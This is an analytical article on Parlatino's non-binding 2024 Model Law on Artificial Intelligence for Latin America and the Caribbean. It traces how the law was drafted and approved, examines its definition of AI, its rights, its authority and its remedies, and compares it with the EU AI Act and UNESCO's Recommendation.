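# Parlatino's Model Law on Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean

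## How Parlatino made the model law and what legal force it has

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, known as Parlatino, approved the 13-article Model Law on Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean on 5 December 2024. A model law is proposed legislation that an international body writes and offers to national legislatures, which may copy, adapt or ignore it. This one lists rights that people should have where AI affects them and describes the work of a national authority that would apply the law. A long explanatory Conceptual Note precedes the articles.

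### Parlatino and the path of a model law

Parlatino began in Lima in 1964 and has been based in Panama since 2008, under an agreement that Panama approved by Law 54 of 2007. Its members are national parliaments, each of which sends a delegation. Parlatino's president, the Cuban deputy Rolando González Patricio, credited the institution with more than 100 model laws at its anniversary session, according to the minutes, *XXXVIII Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2024). A legislator at a meeting five months earlier had put the figure at 112, according to Parlatino's *Reunion de Directiva de Comisiones* (2024). The model laws cover subjects as varied as firearms, migration and school meals.

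Parlatino's institutional treaty gives it broad purposes, including promoting the region's economic and social development and watching over strict respect for human rights. Both appear in the *Declaración*, Parlatino's July 2024 statement on AI. Model laws are one way it pursues these purposes.

A model law starts in one of Parlatino's permanent commissions, which invites experts, circulates a draft and collects comments. The draft then goes to the Mesa Directiva, the small group of elected officers who run Parlatino, and from there to the Governing Board (Junta Directiva), which met three times in 2024. The Assembly, the plenary of national delegations, takes the final vote, but the Board can first approve a document *ad referendum*, that is, provisionally, until the Assembly confirms it. González Patricio told the Assembly in December 2024 that the resolution and declarations before it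 had come by this route. The Board's agenda for March 2024, reproduced in a travel report by the Paraguayan deputy Carlos Núñez (2024), also lists the year's budget for approval subject to the Assembly.

That vote completes the procedure inside Parlatino and changes nothing in any country's law.

### Why the text binds no one

Three days before the Assembly voted, the Cuban deputy Miguel Enrique Charbonet reminded colleagues that Parlatino's model laws "are not binding" and called them a reference that each parliament must adapt to its own circumstances. Charbonet was first vice-president of the Commission on Education, Culture, Science, Technology and Communication (the Education Commission) and had been presenting the AI law to legislators since March. The commission's minutes, *XLI (41ª) Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología* (2024), record his remarks.

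The text of Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* supports that reading. Under Article 1, its purpose is to give countries basic material for judgment when they write new AI laws, update old ones or issue regulations. Countries outside Parlatino may also use it as a reference. Under Article 3, on scope, if a country accepts the proposals, they should apply throughout its territory, to public and private producers of goods and services, and to all activities of the state and organised civil society. Under Article 13, if a country adopts the law, the law should enter into force on publication, and detailed regulations should follow promptly, within whatever period the country thinks suitable.

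The model law is a proposal, and is not binding in a country until that country's legislature enacts it. This applies even to Article 11, which is worded like a treaty and provides that each country "must" make the administrative and legislative changes needed to fulfil the law's aims, in line with its own legal order and its social and economic conditions. The articles contain no procedure for a state to accept the text as an international obligation, no deadline for national parliaments to consider it, and no requirement to report back to Parlatino.

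The model law is also drafted inconsistently. Some articles address the people who will write a national law, while others are worded as though a national parliament had already passed them. In Article 8, for example, "the national State" declares the rules general and obligatory. A legislature would have to separate the instructions from the rules before adopting the text. If it copied all 13 articles unchanged, its statute would instruct "each country" to amend its legislation.

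Ana Olivera, president of Uruguay's Chamber of Representatives, told the Assembly that Parlatino opens paths and each country takes what suits its culture. She added that Parlatino needed to make itself better known, even inside its own member parliaments. Its low profile is a serious weakness, because the model law has no effect unless legislators choose to use it.

### The decision to draft

The AI law grew out of the Education Commission's work on science and technology, which began in 2019. That work included model laws on science and innovation, on internet access, and on neurorights, a set of proposed rights that would protect the brain and mental privacy from misuse of neurotechnology and AI. While preparing the neurorights text, the drafters concluded that the two main threats to mental privacy and personal autonomy were brain-computer interfaces and AI. They had addressed brain-computer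 interfaces but had no separate instrument for AI.

On 29 June 2023 four commissions met jointly at the Panama headquarters. Luis Del Vasto, an official of Panama's authority for government innovation, lectured on the history and uses of AI and the need for legal and ethical rules. AI also reached the agenda as a security issue. The Argentine deputy Ramiro Gutiérrez and the criminal-law specialist Rodrigo Bentaberry argued that existing instruments on firearms urgently needed updating to cover autonomous weapons, which can search for, select and strike a target with almost no human intervention. They warned that such weapons generally end up in the hands of organised crime.

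Three months later, Parlatino's Education Commission decided unanimously to prepare a model law on AI with the help of its "strategic allies". It met in Montevideo during the Second World Summit of Committees of the Future, which are parliamentary bodies that study long-term change. The summit ran from 25 to 27 September 2023 and drew more than 200 legislators from 70 parliaments, who recognised an urgent need for legal frameworks on AI in their final declaration. The commission held part of its meeting jointly with the human rights commission. Minutes from Parlatino (2023) date the meeting to 25 September, the day before Parlatino's then president, Silvia Giacoppo, was due to arrive.

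The law names nine contributors:

- Guillermo Anlló and Eleonora Lamm, of the Montevideo science office of UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture;
- Lydia Garrido, who holds a UNESCO chair in Uruguay on anticipation and resilience;
- Miguel Enrique Charbonet, of the Cuban parliament;
- Rodrigo Goñi Reyes, of the Uruguayan parliament;
- Víctor López Cabrera, a computer scientist at the Technological University of Panama;
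- Verónica Violant Holz, of the University of Barcelona, a specialist in the education of children in hospital;
- María Fernanda González, a quantum physicist and the founder of the company Fregata Space;
- Alfredo Jiménez Barros, Parlatino's technical coordinator.

Parlatino's legal adviser, Raquel Torrijos, appears among the supporting staff. Only two of the nine sat in a parliament, and none is affiliated with a data-protection authority, a consumer agency or another regulator. The group's interests are visible in the text. Article 7 would have the national authority promote the teaching of AI in hospitals as well as schools, and it refers to the right of sick children to an education, which is unusual in an AI law.

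The writing was under way by early January 2024. A footnote in the Conceptual Note gives the number of internet search results for "definition of intelligence" on 5 January.

### The first presentation and the legislators' questions

Charbonet and Gutiérrez presented the draft on 7 March 2024 to a joint meeting of the education, security and health commissions. The minutes, Parlatino's *XL Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024), summarise each legislator's remarks. Most praised the initiative, and a few questioned its contents.

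Senator Arthur Vallejo of Aruba noted that the European Parliament had taken a position on AI in weapons and asked how the regional text reflected that. Charbonet answered that the model law covered military uses and recalled that the region's heads of state had declared it a zone of peace. Gutiérrez pointed to a recent addendum to Parlatino's model law on firearms. His answer was more accurate, at least for the text now on Parlatino's site. None of its 13 articles mentions autonomous weapons, though they appear in the account of the June 2023 meeting and in a reprinted list of ethical principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California.

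Eduard Braam, a senator from Curaçao, said that AI could help countries that still lacked basic services such as water, but that without internet access it became a source of discrimination. Charbonet agreed and referred him to Parlatino's earlier model law on the digital divide. Mónica Palacios of Ecuador described AI being used against politicians in her country. Later that day, Goñi raised the same danger and called for criminal penalties for false messages and images that damage people, parties or the democratic process. The posted articles provide for administrative penalties but create no criminal offences.

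López Cabrera, one of the nine contributors, told the meeting that AI does not think or reason, and that developers had trained the large language models in use on masses of data from outside Latin America. He also said that scientists did not expect superintelligence before 2100 or 2150. The Montevideo declaration, which the law quotes at length, expresses much more concern about AI's future and says that AI might become able to perform any intellectual task a human can. This difference evidently did not prevent the drafters from agreeing on a text.

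The session's practical outcome was a timetable. Louisette Christiaans-Yarzagaray, another senator from Aruba, asked for enough time to read the draft. Charbonet proposed sending it out within a week and taking comments until 30 April, and nobody objected. News reports of the day treated the text as unfinished. Decisiones Panamá's *PARLATINO analiza borrador de ley modelo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) called it a "borrador" (draft), and Prensa Latina, the Cuban news agency, called it a "draft model law".

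### What the Governing Board and the commission did next

According to the March minutes, Charbonet and Jiménez told the commission later on 7 March that the AI law was already on the list for decision by the Mesa Directiva that afternoon and by the Governing Board the next day. This is hard to reconcile with the seven weeks the commission had just given its members to comment, since a final decision by the Board on 8 March would have made the comment period pointless.

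The minutes of the commission's next meeting, on 4 July, clear up part of this. According to Parlatino's *Reunión Extraordinaria de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024), a legislator asked the Board on 8 March to hold back a model law on cultural feasibility in development planning until someone had checked that it would not harm the region's cultural diversity. This law was a separate Education Commission project that had gone to the Board alongside the AI text. The Board allowed 60 days for objections and received none. The commission reviewed the law again and in July unanimously reaffirmed its approval. The minutes contain no Board decision from March on the AI law.

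It is unclear when the commission itself approved the AI text. The July agenda had an item headed "approval of the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence", but there was no recorded vote on the text as a whole. The commission made two decisions under that item. It accepted a request from the Chilean deputy Sara Concha Smith to add the rights of children and adolescents to Article 5, which covers principles and rights. Then Nelsy Lizarazo, the coordinator of a regional campaign for the right to education, asked whether outsiders could still send suggestions, and the commission unanimously reopened comments until 1 September.

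A report to Paraguay's lower house by Carlos Samudio, an adviser who travelled with its delegation, gives the same account (Cámara de Diputados (2024)). But it matches the commission's minutes almost word for word, so it adds little independent confirmation. Charbonet's remarks the next day are better evidence. He told the heads of the other commissions that his would keep working on the AI law in the second half of the year, which seems inconsistent with final approval the afternoon before. The commission met again on 2 December, and those minutes record no vote on the law either. The commission may have treated the July discussion as approval in substance and left the details open, but that is a guess.

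The Board had at least two later chances to take up a revised text. It met in September, shortly after the new deadline for comments, and again in December, on the eve of the Assembly's vote. A second travel report by Núñez (2024) dates the September meeting to around the 12th and 13th.

### The July conference and its declaration

The commission's July meeting was part of an interparliamentary conference on AI that brought five Parlatino commissions together in Panama. Enrique Zapata, of the regional development bank CAF, gave the main lecture. Charbonet presented the model law again, and members of other regional parliaments discussed AI and integration. The conference also approved a declaration, according to the minutes of Parlatino's *Comisión de Derechos Humanos, Justicia y Políticas Carcelarias* (2024).

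The legislators at the conference issued the declaration, a separate document of about two pages, in their own name. They said that every nation in the region should have its own AI policies and rules, and that states should strengthen their sovereignty over strategic and regulatory questions. They wanted AI to improve working conditions, with special attention to the most vulnerable, and to reflect the region's cultural diversity. In the preamble, they called autonomous weapons a serious danger to peace and security. They closed by calling for an international convention on AI.

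The declaration is firmer than the model law on suspending dangerous AI systems. The legislators wanted designers to build risk assessment into AI systems, and regulation to include means of preventing, detecting early or suspending systems whose dangers are unacceptable. The model law gives the national authority general powers to regulate and to punish infringements, but no express power to suspend a system. There was an opportunity to add one, since the same people were discussing both texts on the same day and the comment period stayed open for another eight weeks.

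By October, before the Assembly had voted on it, Parlatino's president was speaking of the model law as finished. In *Palabras del Presidente del PARLATINO, Diputado Rolando González Patricio*, González Patricio (2024) told the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, that Parlatino had "formulated" a model law on AI, and he described what it recommends.

### The Assembly's vote

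The Assembly met in Panama City on 4 and 5 December 2024, in a session that also marked Parlatino's sixtieth anniversary. The secretary general reported that 20 member parliaments had accredited representatives, enough for a quorum, though the attendance list in the minutes has delegations from 18 countries and territories. On the second morning Charbonet presented the AI law and the Assembly approved it unanimously. The minutes cover this in two sentences and record no debate.

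The delegates also unanimously passed four other model laws that morning, on agricultural cooperatives, agroecology, parental responsibility and racial discrimination, along with a resolution and several declarations. They did disagree on an internal matter, when three Chilean deputies voted against the list of officers for the next two years. The vote on the AI law shows that no delegation objected to offering the text as a reference, but it is weak evidence that any of them meant to enact it.

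The minutes give the end of the session as 5 December 2025, but the correct year is 2024. The title page, the agenda and the opening paragraph all give 2024, and the Assembly filled terms of office running from 2024 to 2026. The Education Commission's minutes from the same week contain a similar error.

Parlatino's thirty-eighth ordinary Assembly approved the model law in December 2024. Some accounts date the approval to 2023, when the commission decided to start drafting, or to March 2024, when the law was first presented. Neither date is possible, because the thirty-seventh ordinary Assembly took place in May 2023, before the decision to write the law.

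### Which text the Assembly approved

Parlatino's site has a file with the law's title, which may be the approved version. But the file has no approval date, and its account of the law's origins stops at the September 2023 decision to draft it. Article 4 still refers to "the present *Proyecto*", or draft, of the model law.

The file certainly dates from after the first presentation. Paragraph 7.16, on codes of conduct to protect vulnerable people from discrimination by AI systems, cites the text of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024. Charbonet and Gutiérrez had presented the draft in Panama six days earlier, so the drafters revised at least that passage during or after the first comment period.

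It is doubtful that they revised it again after July. On 4 July the commission agreed to add the rights of children and adolescents to Article 5, but the posted file does not list them there. Concha had asked for the addition to bring Article 5 into line with paragraph 7.5, but in the posted file 7.5 is about informing the public, and the provision on children is 7.15. Either the minute-taker dropped a digit or the legislators were using a version with different numbering. The numbering of Article 7 also jumps from 7.5 to 7.7, which suggests that someone removed a paragraph and did not renumber the rest.

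The posted file could be a draft from between mid-March and early July 2024 that Parlatino never replaced. It could also be the text the Assembly approved, if someone forgot to add the July amendment and remove the word *Proyecto*. The Assembly's minutes do not reproduce the law, so they cannot be used to determine which explanation is right. The uncertainty matters little for most of the law, because the change on children is the only agreed change that is demonstrably missing. However, the list of rights in Article 5 may differ from the one the Assembly approved.

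Parlatino's records from 2024 contain no plan to revise the law after adoption. For 2025, Charbonet proposed five topics for the Education Commission, none of which was AI: emotional health, the regional education plan, the recognition of university degrees, the situation of teachers, and communication.

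## What the law provides: definition, rights, authority and remedies

The 13 articles fill about eight pages of the posted text, and the Conceptual Note fills about eleven. The drafters took much of the wording from texts written for other purposes, which explains several of the law's oddities. The articles on purpose, remedies and procedure follow almost word for word those of the Education Commission's earlier law on neurorights, the *Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos para América Latina y el Caribe* (2023). Most of the rights come from a Spanish university's declaration, and the definition of AI comes from a seminar.

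### The definition of AI

The definition of artificial intelligence is in the Conceptual Note, not in the articles. It follows about three pages on the meaning of intelligence, which quote dictionaries, psychologists and an education plan that Parlatino and UNESCO published in 2005. The plan concludes that intelligence is everything its sources describe and probably much more, but acknowledges that this does not clarify the matter.

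For AI itself, the drafters adopted a definition that the Chilean senator Guido Girardi had presented on 10 December 2021, at a seminar on regulating neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms. Its main elements are:

- AI is a machine's ability to show the same capacities as human beings, such as reasoning, learning, creativity and planning.
- AI refers to systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals.
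- AI systems can adapt their behaviour to some extent and analyse the effects of earlier actions.
- AI may be software, such as a search engine or face recognition, or part of a device, such as a drone or a self-driving vehicle.

Some systems meet one of these elements but not another. A program that scores loan applications plausibly counts as AI under the second element because it analyses data in pursuit of a goal, but it fails the first because it has no creativity and makes no plans. A company accused of breaking the law could therefore argue that its product was not AI. If López Cabrera, one of the law's contributors, was right to tell legislators that AI does not reason, nothing would meet the first element.

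Better wording was available from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which revised its own definition in 2023. That definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A regulator can check whether a system does that without first settling what human intelligence is. *Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025) reports that the EU AI Act has a similar definition and that countries that have adhered to the OECD recommendation include Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru. If one of them copied Parlatino's definition, its statute would depart from wording its government had already endorsed.

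Girardi's text ends with a sensible warning that AI covers too many techniques and contexts for a single discussion. It distinguishes between simple expert systems that give advice and complex algorithms that automatically carry out decisions about individuals. The drafters copied the warning into the Conceptual Note, but the articles treat both kinds of system alike.

### The Conceptual Note as part of the law

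Because AI keeps advancing, Article 2 gives all operators "a wide margin of action" to take up new developments, provided they respect the philosophical and conceptual bases in the Conceptual Note, which "forms an inseparable part of the law". They must also respect the Note's sources and the references in those sources.

Article 2 makes respect for the explanatory Note a condition of using the freedom that the law allows. Such notes do not normally create obligations, though a court may consult one when a provision is unclear. It is also unclear who has to meet the condition, because the drafters did not define "operators". In paragraph 7.8 the word refers to people working in state institutions, but in Article 2 it could just as well mean companies.

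Much of the Note contains nothing that anyone could obey or disobey. It has a long extract from the philosopher Adela Cortina about Michihito Matsuda, a robot candidate that won 4,013 votes in a local election in Tokyo in 2018. It also lists the educational ideas of the French thinker Edgar Morin, among them teaching "earthly identity". Other passages look more like rules. The legal scholar Milagros Otero Parga, for example, argues that machines must never replace people. Article 2 does not help a judge decide whether this argument is one of the law's conceptual bases or only an opinion that the drafters found interesting. A firm that automates a call centre may be breaking the law in the first case but not in the second.

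The sources are also uneven. UNESCO's Recommendation and Cortina's paper, published by Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, are respectable. But the history of AI comes from a blog post on a training company's website, and it jumps from the 1960s to the 1980s. A footnote credits ChatGPT with the passage on the difference between "weak" AI, built for specific tasks, and "strong" AI, with general intelligence. The passage is conventional, but Article 2 makes the Note's sources part of what operators must respect, and nobody can consult this one because the footnote gives no prompt, date or version of ChatGPT.

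At least one reference in the articles is wrong. Paragraph 7.15 cites a 2015 Parlatino text to support sick children's right to education, but the endnote leads to a proposal on preventing sexual abuse.

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by treating the Note as background reading and moving a definition of AI into the articles. It would then have to rewrite Article 2, which gives the Note its legal status.

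### The rights in Article 5

Article 5 reproduces 16 rights from the *Declaración Deusto Derechos Humanos en Entornos Digitales*, issued on 26 November 2018 by the University of Deusto, a Jesuit university in Bilbao. The university offered the declaration as a call for reflection and debate. It committed to promoting the rights within its own sphere and hoped the relevant bodies might eventually implement them. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the declaration.

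The drafters left the 16 rights almost unchanged but added footnotes, for instance to cover the data of people made vulnerable by illness or poverty. They wrote that they had also drawn on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, but the law gives no citation for them. They then added four rights of their own.

| Subject | Rights in Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Transparency and responsibility in the use of algorithms; human review |
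| Personal data and identity | Being forgotten online; privacy; digital identity; digital legacy after death; personal integrity |
| Expression and rest | Freedom of expression online; disconnection |
| Commerce and creative work | Equal opportunity in the digital economy; consumer guarantees; intellectual property |
| The internet itself | Universal access; digital literacy; equal treatment of traffic; a secure network |
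| Added by the drafters | Reparation; alternative dispute resolution; gender perspective; protection from algorithmic bias |

The two rights in the first row apply most directly to AI. Suppose a welfare agency uses software to assess disability benefit claims and rejects an applicant.

Under the first right, the applicant could obtain "meaningful information" about the logic behind the decision and about the possible consequences of the agency's use of personal data. This right also covers decisions that an algorithm only supports, so it would still apply if an official signed the letter. Companies and public bodies must also take responsibility for decisions they make using algorithms.

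The second right protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect their rights or personal development. A human must be able to review any automated decision that affects rights and freedoms. If the software alone rejected the claim, the applicant would be entitled to have a human review it.

Both rights resemble provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR permits fully automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when a person gives explicit consent. Article 5 has no such exceptions, so it is stricter as written.

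A national law would have to fill many gaps. The agency does not expressly have to tell the applicant that it used an algorithm, and someone who does not know this is unlikely to ask about its logic. There is no deadline for a reply and no rule on trade secrets. It is also unclear what counts as meaningful information. An agency can list the factors in a simple points system, but it may be unable to explain a complex model's output in the same way, a difficulty the Conceptual Note acknowledges. The right to human review in Article 5 is ambiguous too. It could mean that a person must take part before a decision takes effect, or that the software may decide first and a person must reconsider on request, which would be a very different system to run. Article 5 also does not require the reviewer to have the expertise or the power to reverse the result.

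Many of the other rights concern the internet in general. The rights to choose among secure means of payment and to decide what happens to one's social media accounts after death may be worth having, but they have little to do with AI. The older rights that do bear on AI can conflict. The right to be forgotten entitles people to have personal data removed from search engines, while the right to free expression treats the removal of search results as an unlawful restriction. A court could balance the two, because the expression clause requires respect for other rights, but the law gives it no test for doing so.

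Protection from bias is the clearest of the four additions. Providers of AI services, public or private, must take positive steps to prevent, repair and mitigate bias in algorithms and automated decisions. Under the weaker clause on gender, the same providers should tend towards respecting and encouraging a gender perspective. The right to alternative dispute resolution covers mediation and arbitration in which humans make the decisions.

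The right to reparation is potentially far-reaching. It entitles people to full compensation for harm from the use of AI, unless they caused the harm through their own negligence, lack of skill or intent. They do not appear to have to prove that anyone else was at fault. But the model law does not specify who pays. In the benefit case, it could be the agency, the company that built the software or the firm that supplied the data.

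That gap appears throughout the law. The bias clause groups providers of "information, instrumentation, access and use" of AI, without separate duties for developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. The developer may have chosen the training data and the agency may have set the cut-off score. Only one of those choices may have caused the bias, but if both parties have the same general duty, each can blame the other.

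### Neurorights

Article 5 ends by recommending that "the model law" treat neurorights as fundamental elements to guarantee and protect. This recommendation is odd because it appears in the model law itself, and it is unclear whether neurorights are part of the text or a suggestion for a later one. The article summarises their purpose but refers readers elsewhere for the details.

Parlatino's neurorights law lists seven neurorights. The first five are mental privacy, identity and personal autonomy, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from algorithmic bias. They largely match the concerns that the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and colleagues raised in *Nature* in 2017. The sixth is a right against interference with one's neural connections without free, express and informed consent.

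The seventh right would matter most to AI companies. It is the right not to be the involuntary or uninformed subject of any process that could interfere with a person's cognition, expressly including hypnosis and suggestion. Read literally, it could cover a recommendation algorithm designed to keep people watching videos. It could also cover ordinary advertising, though the drafters presumably didn't intend that.

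The emphasis on neurorights reflects a regional preference. *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* (Aniballi, 2025) observes that Latin America, with Chile as the leading example, has written such rights into constitutional law, while Europe has relied on data protection and AI regulation. However, neurorights add little to the rest of Article 5 for a country that wants to regulate hiring software or automated benefit decisions.

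### The Competent Authority

Under Article 6, each country would choose a Competent Authority in line with its constitution and institutions. Article 7 lets the country define that body's functions too, but sets out a minimum list. The main tasks are to:

- issue general regulations and technical plans that guarantee the "correct use" of AI;
- judge infringements administratively and impose sanctions;
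- include AI legislation in national, sectoral and local development plans;
- train officials, companies, schools and the general public;
- inform people about the risks of AI;
- promote the updating of constitutional and other rights;
- promote the anonymisation of data on all platforms and databases;
- encourage the use of AI in education and health, and identify sources of funding.

The model law makes one authority responsible for both promoting AI and enforcing the rules on its use. This is a lot for one body, and the two tasks can conflict. An authority that has spent years persuading hospitals to adopt AI may be slow to punish a hospital for using it badly. Many countries separate promotion from enforcement for this reason. The drafters could have suggested the same, or at least required separate departments within the authority.

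The articles also do not guarantee the authority's independence. They do not cover how its head is appointed or removed, how long the term lasts or where the budget comes from. A government could choose one of its own ministries as the authority. In the benefit case, the authority might then be part of the same ministry as the welfare agency whose conduct it had to judge.

Article 7 does not expressly give the authority basic powers to demand documents, enter premises or test a system. Even an independent authority could therefore hardly establish whether the benefit software was biased unless the agency and its supplier cooperated.

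Some of the tasks need narrowing. Anonymising all databases is not a sensible general goal, since a hospital has to know whose records it is reading. Other tasks, such as public information and training, are sound but modest, and a government could start on them now without enacting the law.

### Court action, reparation and sanctions

Article 8 provides that the rules apply to everyone living in the country, regardless of location, schooling or income. They are to apply "in conditions of quality and affordability", a phrase better suited to a public service than to legal rules.

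Article 9, the most usable provision in the law, would give every person a fast court action against an unlawful act or omission that harms, restricts or threatens their rights. They could sue a public authority or a private party, and could sue over an imminent threat before any harm occurs. The action would be available only if no other judicial remedy were more suitable. The model is *amparo*, a quick procedure for protecting constitutional rights that lawyers in the region would recognise. The wording is very close to the *amparo* clause in Article 43 of Argentina's constitution.

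The applicant for disability benefit could use this action to demand the human review that the agency had refused. But the gain would be limited where *amparo* already exists, because the applicant might be able to bring the same case without Article 9. When the drafters adapted the neurorights text, they also replaced its protection of a person's brain and mental privacy with protection of a person's "rights as a citizen". A court could read that phrase as excluding foreign residents, even though the action is open to "every person" and Article 8 covers all inhabitants.

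In a declaration on mental integrity, Parlatino (2025) cited the neurorights law with pride and called for an urgent legal action modelled on habeas corpus, *amparo* and habeas data (which protects personal data). Article 9 of the neurorights law had already proposed a fast action of that general kind, so Parlatino evidently felt that one was still needed.

Article 10 provides for full reparation of damage caused by AI used without consent or with poor information. This rule also comes from the neurorights law, where it makes sense because a doctor or company can ask for consent before attaching a device to someone's head. It fits AI less well, because a patient may agree to an AI diagnosis, receive accurate information about it and still be harmed by a defective system. Article 10 would not help that patient, but the broader right to reparation in Article 5 might. A national legislature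 should pick one of the two standards.

The sanctions are the least complete part. The authority must impose them "in accordance with the legal provisions", but the law lists no infringements, sets no fines and has no scale of seriousness. Article 12 leaves the procedure to later regulations, which must ensure that accused parties receive notice, can defend themselves and present evidence, and can appeal to the administrative courts. These are proper safeguards, but in many legal systems only a statute can create an offence and fix its penalty, so regulations could not supply what is missing here. Under the current text, the authority could find that the welfare agency had broken the law but have no penalty to impose.

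In *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, written for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena argues that a Latin American AI law should include human rights impact studies, transparency and the protection of personal data. Article 5 of Parlatino's text addresses the last two, but no article requires anyone to carry out an impact study.

### Drafting errors and the case for a broad text

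Comparison with the earlier neurorights law shows why the model law has no paragraph 7.6. The drafters dropped the earlier law's paragraph 7.5, on teaching neurorights in early childhood, and moved the next paragraph up without renumbering the rest. No rule on AI seems to have been lost. Sara Concha Smith cited paragraph 7.5 on children, perhaps because she was reading a version that still had the dropped paragraph.

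Paragraph 7.17 has a long opening about the speed of technological change and officials' need for good information, but no main clause. The same sentence in the neurorights law ends with an instruction to establish scientific advice for government. In paragraph 7.17, the drafters broke the grammar by inserting "así como" ("as well as") before that instruction, and deleting those two words would repair it.

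The word *Proyecto* in Article 4 also comes from the neurorights law, so it is poor evidence that the posted file is a draft. The date on the file's last page, 12 March 2024, is better evidence. It cannot be exactly right, since paragraph 7.16 cites a text adopted a day later, but it suggests that these errors are in the version sent out for comment and not necessarily in the one the Assembly approved.

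The law's vagueness is a more serious problem than its slips, and it was deliberate. According to Parlatino's minutes, López Cabrera told legislators in March 2024 that the law was a broad proposal that countries could adapt to their local circumstances. Charbonet defended the wide margin of action by saying that AI was advancing ever faster. The neurorights law's drafters had similarly explained in its preamble that they avoided too many specifics because each country would have to adapt the text to its own social, economic and legal conditions.

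Borbón, Borbón and colleagues (2023), in *El preocupante clausulado de la Ley Modelo de Neuroderechos del Parlatino*, had already advised countries not to adopt the neurorights law, at least as worded. They objected to its ambiguous, abstract and general rules, and wanted legislation on specific matters, based on the real risks of the technology. Their objection to vague rules also applies to the AI law, because so many of the articles are the same, but their objections to the neuroscience do not.

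The drafters' reply is persuasive on the type of authority and the size of fines. Brazil and Aruba could hardly use the same kind of authority, and a fine that would deter a company in one country might be trivial or ruinous in another. But countries differ little in their need to hold someone responsible for a biased system, or to set a deadline for responding when a person asks for an explanation. On these points, the drafters could have proposed a rule and invited legislatures to change it, or offered two or three alternatives.

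The neurorights law, from which the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence was adapted, sets limits specific enough for a judge to apply. Brain imaging that reveals mental activity requires both a court order and the person's informed consent, and evidence obtained by invading someone's mental integrity is unacceptable. The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence drops these paragraphs and sets no equivalent limits on, say, face recognition by the police.

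The argument that general wording keeps up with technology is even weaker. Although such wording ages better than a list of current products, Article 2 ties it to a fixed essay written in early 2024, so any country that adopted the whole law would have to keep amending the essay as well.

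## How the law deals with risk, compared with the EU AI Act and UNESCO's Recommendation

The model law has no risk tiers, which would impose heavier duties on AI systems that could do more harm. It also has no list of high-risk systems and no prohibited uses. The same rules apply to a program that suggests songs and one that screens benefit claims. Some accounts call the law risk-based, perhaps because the Conceptual Note discusses dangers at length and refers readers to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which did have tiers.

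### Dangers, warnings and codes of conduct

The Note takes its dangers from two sources. The first, a training company's blog post that the Note also used for its history of AI, lists five ethical challenges: bias, opaque decisions, the privacy and security of data, lost jobs, and uncertainty about who is responsible when a system acts autonomously. The second, Carmen Troncoso of the firm Paradigma Digital, lists eight dangers for personal data. Her list overlaps with the blog post's but adds excessive collection, mass tracking, wrong decisions in fields such as health and justice, and processing without informed consent.

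Both lists are reasonable, but the drafters did not rank the dangers or attach any consequence to them. For example, the Note includes the question of whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner is responsible when a self-driving car causes an accident, but the articles contain no answer.

The Note also borrows a test from a doctoral course in development planning. Under this test, AI should achieve its purpose quickly, cheaply and with as few negative effects as possible, and planners should ask whether the purpose is worth pursuing. The test is sensible, but nobody has to apply it before deploying a system.

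Under paragraph 7.5, the Competent Authority must inform the public about AI's potential risks and adverse consequences. Under paragraph 7.10, it must encourage AI on the principle that the technology's effects on people should be monitored and evaluated, wording that comes from a 2019 UNESCO text on AI in education. The right to reparation in Article 5 includes a right to advance information about risks and possible damage, whether the AI comes from a business or a public service. Together with the duty to prevent bias, this right is the closest the law comes to requiring an operator to act in advance. A national law would still have to specify what the warning must contain and who must give it.

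Under paragraph 7.16, national authorities must draw up codes of conduct on assessing and preventing harm to vulnerable people, and encourage others to do the same, because AI systems can repeat historical patterns of discrimination or create new ones. The paragraph's source is the European Parliament's *Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the March 2024 version of the EU AI Act.

The Model Law uses the EU AI Act's reason for strict rules to support a voluntary measure. Its words on discrimination come from the Act's explanation of why credit scoring is high-risk, a classification that brings binding duties, but its codes come from an article on voluntary commitments. The Model Law is firmer than the Act in requiring authorities to produce codes rather than just encourage them, though none of its articles obliges a company to follow one.

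### What Parlatino took from UNESCO

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Like the model law, it is not binding. It sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas in which governments should act.

Parlatino copied the names of all the values and principles in UNESCO's Recommendation and referred readers to that document for the explanations. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The principles include proportionality and "do no harm", safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability.

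Most of the substance of UNESCO's principles is in their explanations. Under the principle of proportionality, anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to justify the choice. The method should suit a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary to achieve it, respect human rights, fit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis. The same principle rules out using AI for social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) or mass surveillance. Under the principle of human oversight, people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The model law includes none of these requirements or limits.

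The Model Law also leaves out the first policy area in UNESCO's Recommendation, ethical impact assessment. Under this policy, governments should set up a procedure, particularly for public authorities, to predict how an AI system will affect people's rights, vulnerable groups, work and the environment, and to reduce the risks. The omission is hard to explain, because two of the nine contributors worked for UNESCO. The Model Law says it does not quote more on ethics because long extracts would make the document unwieldy, yet it explains transdisciplinarity and "religar", a way of joining and separating knowledge.

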